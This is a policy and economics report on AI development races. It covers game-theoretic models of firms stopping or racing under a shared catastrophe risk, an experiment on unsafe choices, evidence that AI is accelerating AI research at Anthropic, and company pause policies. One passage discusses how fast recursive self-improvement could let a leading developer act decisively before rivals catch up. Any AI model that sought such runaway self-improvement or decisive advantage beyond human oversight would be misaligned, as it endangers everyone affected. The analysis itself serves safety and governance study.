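Each firm's technology advances at the same constant speed until the firm stops, and it cannot restart. Profit rises with a firm's own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. It depends only on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, and rises as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, the disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

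This risk is shared, as the risk of igniting the atmosphere would have been. It is as if the first firm to cross a hidden line would ruin both, so a second firm close behind the leader adds no danger.

A firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the proportional growth rate of its profit from advancing exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose its profit grows at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time and the hazard rate is 0.5. Advancing for a hundredth of a unit raises all its future profits by 0.8%, but carries a 0.5% chance of losing them all. Continuing is worthwhile, and remains so until the hazard rate reaches 0.8. The firm's patience doesn't affect this, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

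### How far the frontier goes

When both firms are still active, the outcome also depends on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits in every equilibrium. In their main example, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with a firm's own technology at rate β = 0.3. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ = 0.2 and grows at rate κ = 0.4. The parameter γ sets how strongly a firm's share depends on its lead. The firms always split the prize evenly if γ is 0, while a lead of one unit brings 73% of it if γ is 1.

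The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. If it kept going, it would expect to gain share as it pulled ahead, so its profit would grow at β + γ/2. When γ is 0, that growth rate is 0.3, which the hazard rate reaches when the frontier is at about 1.0. When γ is 1, the growth rate is 0.8, which the hazard rate reaches when the frontier is at about 3.5.

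The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. With γ at 1, the firm would stop when the frontier reaches 1.9. It then has about 87% of the prize, with little share left to gain, and its profit is growing at 0.43, the same as the hazard rate. A real rival can't be further behind than this, and in this model a more advanced rival gives a firm at least as much reason to continue, so the last firm to stop goes at least this far.

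The hazard rate also gives the chance that the disaster happens before the frontier reaches each point.

| Contest | Frontier when the last firm stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| No contest for share (γ = 0) | 1.0 | 22% |
| Contest for share (γ = 1), lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Contest for share (γ = 1), upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

The contest for share is a waste for the firms, because neither gains share if both advance together. Each firm's profit then grows at only 0.3, and both would do best to stop together at 1.0, whatever γ is. But with γ at 1, both advance to 3.5 in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, where one firm has the role of stopping first. At the example's discount rate of 0.1, that outcome is worth about 31% less to each firm than stopping together at 1.0, and about 27% less than if neither had advanced at all.

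The two limits can be closer together. In another of their examples, where better technology lowers a firm's production costs and the hazard rate is constant, the limits are 0.51 and 0.59.

### Why a visible stop is answered

The upper limit holds because each firm can see the other stop. Suppose both firms have reached 3.5 in the contest example and one of them stops. The other could still gain share by going on, but the hazard rate is now as high as that gain and will soon be higher, so the second firm stops at once too. The first firm can work this out in advance, so it knows that stopping won't leave it behind and has no reason to go further. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each can count on all the remaining firms to stop too.

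If one firm stops at 1.0, its rival also stops, but not until the frontier reaches about 2.3, by which time the rival has 79% of the prize. An agreement to stop together at 1.0 would fail without some way to enforce it, because each firm would be better off carrying on while the other stopped. Seeing a rival's choices therefore limits the race but doesn't make the firms stop where they would jointly like to. In the two-developer example, the firms faced a coordination problem, and moving in turn was enough to reach the better outcome. At 1.0 the firms here face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, which becomes a coordination problem only at 3.5, when the danger has grown enough.

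This result is fairly reassuring about very dangerous technology but rather bad news for moderately dangerous technology. It also relies on the strong assumptions that both firms know the hazard rate, agree about it, and know that the other will act sensibly. It would be less reassuring if the firms disagreed about the danger by a factor of ten.

### When a stop is noticed late

A company may find out only weeks or months later that a rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of random length to their model. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the shared risk.

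They illustrate the effect with a simpler example, which starts when both firms would already like to stop together. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is constant at 1, so a continuing race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. For every unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.74.

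Stopping first is worth between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the rival finds out. It is worth 4.7 if the average delay is one unit, 2.2 if it is four, and 1.18, the same as racing forever, if it is 15. If the delay is longer than that, a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop, so racing forever is an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Stopping together is also still an equilibrium, so slow news makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

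The limit of 15 units is 15 times as long as the race would last on average, and the chance that the rival finds out before disaster strikes is only about 6%. A firm should still leave the race at those odds, because in this example the race is so likely to end badly that the firm has little to lose. The limit is lower when firms care less about the future. At a discount rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would be three units.

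If news travels faster than the limit, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but perhaps not immediately. Each would rather stop second, because the firm that stops second gains ground during the delay. Both may therefore hold out for a while, as in a war of attrition, each hoping that the other will give up first. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the frontier overshoots the upper limit on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay. (The proof requires that a rival's progress keeps hurting a stopped firm, and that the hazard rate and this harm stay bounded.) When the delay is short, a firm gains little by holding out, while every moment of continued racing harms both firms substantially.

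#### What faster progress does to a delay

The technology in this model advances at constant speed, so the model leaves out autocatalytic development. Acceleration seems most likely to matter during the delay before a company learns that a rival has stopped. If that delay is two months, capability grows by 12% in that time when it doubles every year, and by 41% when it doubles every four months. With equally good monitoring, a company that waits for confirmation would therefore go more than three times as far past the point at which both should have stopped. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the overshoot is larger still.

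Faster progress has less effect on whether the firms race at all. In the simple example, the longest delay at which stopping first is worthwhile depends on the discount rate and the ratio of the gains from advancing to its dangers. If technology moved twice as fast and each step were as dangerous as before, the gains and dangers per unit of time would both double, and the limit would still be 15 units. In this example, faster progress makes late news more harmful but does not make an endless race easier to sustain.

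Companies can also slow down without stopping, and they may hide what they have built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models this. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of that knowledge. The hazard rate rises with the gap. Firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace if each firm's capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment. So if a company announces every product but not the stronger systems it uses internally, its rivals may have too little information to keep to a slower pace.

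### When a rival may never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would respond to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each firm may be one that never stops. They call such firms "crazy", but in the example a rational firm could behave the same way. If it put the hazard rate at 0.4 when everyone else put it at 1, it would always consider its profit growth of 0.5 worth the danger. Trusting a rival therefore includes believing that it takes the risk seriously.

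The results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is responsive, meaning that it would stop if it learned that its rival had. With the same numbers as before and an average delay of two units, there are three zones:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race, because a firm that stopped would probably do so for nothing.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Responsive firms may all stop at once because each expects the others to, or they may all race because nobody is willing to stop first.
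- Above about 17%, a firm would stop first rather than take part in a race that it expected to last forever. Two responsive firms may still race forever, because each may hold out in the hope that the other will stop, but there is a limit on how likely this is. At 50% trust the limit is about 4%.

These percentages seem low. An endless race becomes unavoidable only when a firm is more than 90% sure that its rival would never stop, because racing in the example is almost worthless compared with stopping together. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the boundaries move from 9% and 17% to 64% and 90%. The three zones are therefore more informative than the figures. As in the stag hunt, holding back takes more trust when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

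#### How more transparency can hurt

Within a certain range, faster news makes restraint impossible for firms that distrust each other. The table shows what four courses of action are worth to a responsive firm that thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is responsive too.

| Average delay | Stop at an agreed time, as a responsive rival would | Break the agreement, and stop only on seeing the rival stop | Stop first, when the rival is racing | Race forever, when the rival is racing |
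|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 units | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four units, each firm does better by keeping the agreement than by waiting to see whether its rival keeps it (1.51 against 1.42), because waiting prolongs the danger for a long time even if the rival has already stopped. With a delay of one unit, waiting prolongs the danger only briefly, so each firm prefers to wait for proof (1.65 against 1.51). But if both wait, neither gets proof, and neither wants to stop first (1.07 against 1.18), so the only equilibrium is an endless race.

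With a delay of half a unit, a responsive rival would react quickly enough to make stopping first slightly better than racing (1.20 against 1.18), so a race that is certain to go on forever would no longer be an equilibrium. But two responsive firms could still race forever with a probability of up to about 90%, and even instant news would lower this limit only to about 30%. If firms thought there was less than about a 5% chance that their rival was responsive, no amount of transparency would help.

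This suggests that moderately good monitoring might undermine an agreement that firms would have kept without it. The result requires a particular combination of low trust and medium delay, and with other numbers the middle zone may not exist. It also assumes that a firm can delay its stop without being punished. Since the problem comes from each firm waiting for the other, a treaty that sets a date and a penalty might remove the temptation to wait. In the model, firms also cannot earn trust in advance, for example by keeping a smaller promise.

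### If the danger remains after everyone stops

The analysis so far assumes that stopping ends the danger. That assumption fits an experiment that might go wrong, but not a weapon that somebody may still use. A country that stops building nuclear warheads still faces the danger from the ones it and its rivals already have.

Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the case in which the hazard rate stays at whatever level the frontier reached. A firm then faces that hazard whether or not it continues, so the only downside of advancing is the permanent increase in the hazard rate. Future profits are also worth less to a firm that may not survive to earn them. A firm should therefore continue while its proportional gain in profit exceeds λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast it is rising and *r* is the discount rate.

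Because λ is now in the denominator, a higher constant background risk means the firms have less to lose by advancing. In the contest example with no contest for share, the firms stop at about 1.0 whether or not the danger persists, though this match is a coincidence of the numbers. With a constant 0.1 added to the hazard rate, the firms never start if the danger ends when they stop, because the hazard rate is already 0.3. If the danger persists, they go on to about 2.7.

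The contest for share makes this much worse. The hazard rate in the example grows at 0.4, so λ′/(*r* + λ) can never exceed 0.4. With γ at 1, a firm tied with its rival expects its profit to grow at 0.8, so no hazard rate would be high enough to make it stop. A severe risk stops this race only if it is still growing fast relative to its current level.

This reverses the common hope that the parties to a race will stop once things look dangerous enough. It could also mean that reducing a danger unrelated to the race, such as the risk of war, makes firms more careful with the technology, because they have more of a future to protect. The argument depends on the assumption that firms weigh their own survival in this way. A firm's managers may leave within a few years, in which case neither danger would matter much to them.

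Two other changes could matter as much. If firms can resume after stopping, the upper limit no longer holds. Each firm might race past it, expecting its rival to resume, but the threat of resuming might also make both stop earlier. If a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, its departure makes the race safer for the leader, which may then go further. Fudenberg and Koh offer this last point as a conjecture and are still working on the case where firms can resume. Most real pauses are reversible, so that case is probably the more important gap.

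### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that people reason carefully about what their rivals will do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a small race for money. They recruited participants online between June 2024 and July 2025 and paired them at random. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. They then saw each other's choice and how far ahead or behind they were.

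A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players 2 each. If the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

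Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

#### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also expected people's attitude to gambling to affect how often they made unsafe choices in the race. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants' choices from the second round onwards, the average share of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. Participants' attitude to gambling, measured by which of six gambles they picked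 in a separate test, didn't predict their choices in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results. Its participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to gambling. The 10% group also took part later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the risk.

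The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is striking because the stakes were very different. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe could each expect 59 points. Two who were always unsafe could each expect 27 points with the 60% maximum and only 7 with the 90% maximum. Many players kept taking risks even though both players in a race would have done much better by being safe.

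#### Responding to a rival's last choice

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han chose new analyses to look for other patterns. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. Because these analyses were exploratory, the results need confirmation from new data.

In their simplest model that includes previous choices, the coefficient for the rival's last choice is 0.863. This is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so an unsafe choice by the rival multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by e^0.863, or about 2.4. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafely after a safe choice by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

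The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The table converts the coefficients from three models into odds. The fuller model allows the effects of previous choices and race position to depend on each other, and adjusts for the player's first-round choice. The last model, which follows the registered plan, also allows each pair to have its own general tendency to be unsafe.

| Change | Simplest model | Fuller model | Model with a separate level for each pair |
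|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was unsafe | 2.4 times the odds | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Player is one step further ahead | 1.11 times | 0.74 times | 0.75 times |

(In the last two columns, the first row applies to players whose own last choice was safe, and the second to rounds after both players had chosen safe development.)

In all three models, unsafe choices tend to follow a rival's unsafe choices, although the last estimate falls just short of statistical significance. The smaller figure may mean that some pairs were more reckless throughout. But players who provoked each other in the first few rounds would also end up as a reckless pair, so the adjustment may remove part of the real effect. None of the models isolates the causal effect of a rival's choice, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

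The evidence that players took risks because they were falling behind is weaker, although the study's title emphasises it. In the simplest model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make an unsafe choice, though this could be chance. In the fuller model, each extra step ahead cuts the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter after a round in which both players were safe. If the player's own last choice was unsafe, the model implies that each extra step ahead raises the odds by about a fifth. The players seem to have copied their rivals, but it is much less clear that they took risks to catch up.

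#### Four simple strategies

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population of players who play the same game with four strategies and tend to adopt the successful ones. A player may always choose safe, always choose unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last choice. The two copying strategies are versions of tit-for-tat, which is common when people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

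If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the equilibria depend on the maximum risk. Below about 52%, the only equilibrium is both players being unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, so the 60% and 90% groups faced a coordination problem. This may help explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% changed so little, since in either group a player who expects an unsafe rival has no reason to be safe.

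When players can also use copying strategies, always being safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move at the start, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds, that single move carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. At that maximum, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. A player who does this stays half a step behind an unsafe rival and never wins, but losing the race is better than winning it with a 90% chance of losing everything.

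When people strongly copy successful strategies, the model predicts that unsafe choices nearly vanish at high risk, but they did not in the experiment. The model fits the results only when people copy success weakly and often switch strategies at random. This fit shows that the strategies are compatible with the data, but it is little evidence that people used them, because there were only three groups to fit.

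#### Private and shared risk

The experiment's most important limitation is that reckless players risked only their own winnings, and a setback never left the rival worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can ruin both firms. The best strategy at the 90% maximum, staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the risk, would not protect against a shared disaster.

If the risk were shared, people might be more careful, because hurting others seems worse than gambling with their own money. Or they might be less careful because, as in the airline example, a rival's unsafe choices would leave them exposed whatever they did. A fairly cheap way to find out would be to repeat the experiment with a setback that wipes out both players' earnings.

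The experiment's other limits are more familiar. The players were members of the public with a few pounds at stake, not executives with a board and a safety team. They couldn't talk, make promises or stop. They saw each other's choices immediately after every round, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when news is slow. It does give some support to one of the models' assumptions, that people respond to what they see a rival do. The response works in both directions, since players whose rivals had just been safe were more likely to be safe themselves.

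## AI used in AI research, and whether a lead grows or leaks away, 2024 to 2026

In that experiment, being ahead didn't help a player move faster. AI development may work differently, because companies use their best models to help build the next ones. Whether this turns a small lead into a large one depends partly on how soon rivals obtain what the leader discovers.

### How much of the research AI does

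In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

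Anthropic's own models rated the work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is so large that generous ratings probably don't explain all of it. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into faster research. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

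Other measurements have similar limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). That suggests researchers find the AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

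Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary a lot. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the model sped up their labour by a factor of about 1.55.

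### A doubling of Anthropic's pace

As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. But on 5 November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

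The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, the scores would have risen about a fifth faster than before without AI's help.

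METR also learned that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. It treated this as very weak evidence, because the figure came from quick, informal staff polls and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Anthropic's overall progress has only roughly doubled.

The report is better evidence than Anthropic's own index because outsiders did the analysis and measured results. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. The index may also overstate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been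 unusually slow.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an acceleration that continues by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what it would take for progress to keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

Their calculation uses "algorithmic efficiency", which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. It has three steps:

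- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. This suggests that when efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.
- Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. (For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.)
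- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to add at least 15%. (They measure this in logarithms; with ordinary compounding it is closer to 17%.)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, assuming that AI was no help in February 2025. Claude's score rose by 16 points between the models they compare, so the gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half. More people and computers have to supply the rest, so the researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

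This is compatible with METR's finding that progress has doubled. Suppose each 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to a further 0.25%, and so on. The improvements add up to 2%, just as Schelling's two wary countries went from a 5% danger to 10% by reacting to each other. A loop in which each improvement leads to another about half as large can therefore roughly double the speed of progress in the long run, as long as people and computers keep being added. The total has no limit only when each improvement leads to another at least as large, which corresponds to a φ of 1 or more in the growth equation.

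The conclusion depends on which estimates are used. If Redwood's guess of 1.55 replaces the reported fourfold gain, each point adds less than 3%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a gain of 9% per point would exceed. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the last four points alone had doubled productivity, each would have added about 19%.

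In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for showing that the loop is weak.

#### Diminishing returns

The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's calculation, using Redwood's guess, also gives a more than fivefold shortfall, so Naam's figure is within the range of reasonable estimates. His main reasons, as summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement makes the next harder, and that faster progress will need exponentially more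 money and computing power.

He also argued in September that there was no sign of progress speeding up. That was easier to defend before METR's report. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain most of the record without an acceleration, but unreleased models make this much harder. The argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on that record.

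*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. METR tested a similar idea using a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The volunteers had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, but they made only small contributions. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why early gains don't reliably predict later ones.

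Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose training involves two stages of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that stage took no time at all, training would be only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by a part of the work that AI can't yet improve.

### Gains in other fields

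AI's effect on other fields shows the same pattern. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while laboratory methods may take months or years. This has saved biologists a lot of work, but a new medicine still needs clinical trials, which knowing a protein's shape doesn't shorten much.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had suggested a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Better chips in turn help train better AI. AlphaEvolve also made one important piece of code for training Google's models 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by only about 1%.

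Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, offers a more favourable comparison. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went in about three years from struggling to add four-digit numbers to, by his account, solving a Millennium Prize problem. The comparison is strongest for programming, where a computer can easily check the result, and weaker for ideas that developers can test only by training a large model. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check while messier work, including much of the economy, changes slowly.

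### The case that a lead compounds

Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for staying ahead of China relied on the idea that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into about a year. The *AI 2027* scenario, published the following year, also assumes that automating AI research leads to a very fast takeoff, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. The reasoning is that a company whose AI matches its best researchers can run a huge number of copies. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers now produce the biggest advances, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with millions of automated researchers could then design each generation of AI much faster than the last.

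A lead can become more valuable in this situation without getting longer. In Gan's model, the second half of the progress takes only three months, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway there when the leader finished. If the leader could do something decisive in those three months, it wouldn't matter that the rival was about to catch up.

Cunningham and colleagues also think small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power during an acceleration. They don't estimate how likely this is, and their calculation gives a reason for doubt. A leader has already found the easier improvements, so its next ones are harder. If its better AI makes up for only half of that extra difficulty, it will progress at a lower percentage rate than a follower with the same staff and computers, and its lead will shrink even if no discoveries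 leak. Better AI therefore compounds a lead between equally well-funded companies only if the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

But a leader usually has other advantages. A better model may bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and researchers. This money could make a lead compound before the use of better AI in research does.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The main evidence that leads erode comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best of these had been an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index behind the best closed models. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

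Other comparisons suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, a lag of seven or eight months doesn't suggest that the lead is growing rapidly.

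Leads among the top companies are shorter. Among the released models in Epoch's table, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Some of these changes were by less than a point, well within the margin of error. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The scores work like chess ratings, so people would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

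Rivals catch up by making their own discoveries and by learning from the leader. They can read its publications, hire its staff, or train their models on the output of a better model, which is called distillation. According to Transformer, distillation can help a smaller company as much as having several times the computing power. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used it illicitly.

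A company can limit these spillovers by keeping its best models to itself. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so comparisons of public models may miss part of its lead. The company also withheld evidence from METR's published report, partly because it feared giving others "a roadmap" to go faster, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help rivals and that it can keep at least some of them secret.

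### An equation for the gap

A simple equation, which is only an illustration, combines the two effects. Let *G* be the gap between the leader and its rival in ECI points. Feedback widens the gap at rate *f*, and spillovers close it at rate *s*, so

d*G*/d*t* = (*f* − *s*)*G*.

The gap grows only if *f* exceeds *s*. The table uses monthly rates and starts with a gap of 10 points.

| Feedback (*f*) | Spillovers (*s*) | Change per month | Gap after a year |
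|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | −14% | 1.7 points |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | +11% | 33 points |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | +5% | 18 points |

The last row has the same weak feedback as the first, but the leader keeps most of its discoveries secret. Secrecy can therefore make a lead start to compound even if AI gets no better at research.

Nobody has measured *f* or *s*, but the data on open models are evidence against the middle row for the period they cover. A gap of 7 points growing 11% a month would pass 8 points in the second month, but Epoch's two estimates are further apart in time than that. The data are weaker evidence about the leading companies' unreleased models, or about the months since May 2026.

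The first row doesn't fit the data well either, because the gap between open and closed models has persisted instead of disappearing. One explanation is that the leader has a steady advantage, such as more chips. If this advantage adds one point a month whatever the size of the gap, then with *f* at 0.10 and *s* at 0.25, the gap settles at about 6.7 points. At that size, the point added each month offsets the 15% that leaks away. If better AI raises *f* to 0.20, the gap triples to 20 points but still levels off instead of compounding.

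The equation also treats *s* as fixed. If AI helps followers copy discoveries faster, *s* may rise along with *f*. But if progress becomes as fast as in Gan's model, even spillovers that take four months may come too late.

### Racing on a mistaken belief

Developers have to act on what they believe about *f* and *s*, and a false belief can be enough to start a race. In the two-developer example with a 40% danger, suppose the prize would actually split 80–20, so both developers could settle on being careful. If both think that a lead compounds and expect a 90–10 split, they go fast and average 18 each, instead of the 50 each they would get by being careful.

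Both developers may go fast even if only one makes this mistake. If the other knows that the split is 80–20 but also knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to go fast, and its best reply is to go fast too (18 against 12). A company may therefore race even if it doesn't believe that leads compound, because it thinks its rival believes they do.

The mistake is hard to correct in time because a gap of 8 points that grows by 11% a month gains less than a point in the first month, while the uncertainty range for a single model's ECI score is often 8 to 10 points wide. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, partly because outsiders depend on the patchy information that companies choose to release.

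After METR's report, the AI Futures Project and several other forecasters revised their predictions, mostly towards faster progress, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. But METR measured only how quickly Anthropic was advancing, and Anthropic's doubling is no evidence of a growing lead if OpenAI and Google have sped up by as much. Comparable measurements from all three would help to show whether the lead is growing, and the companies could publish their rates of progress without revealing their methods.

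## Company safety rules and pauses that depend on rivals, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published policies on which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several also stated what they might do if a rival used weaker safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below it. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the precautions for that level were ready.

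Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) quadrupled. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that training could not reach that level between two tests. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's safety rules took little account of rivals. The company measured the danger of its models against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left other companies' AI out of the comparison. It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its rules, in consultation with governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling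 up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

This is a promise to be careful whatever the others do. In the two-developer example, it makes sense if the danger is above 60%, or if a developer thinks a disaster would be much worse than losing the prize.

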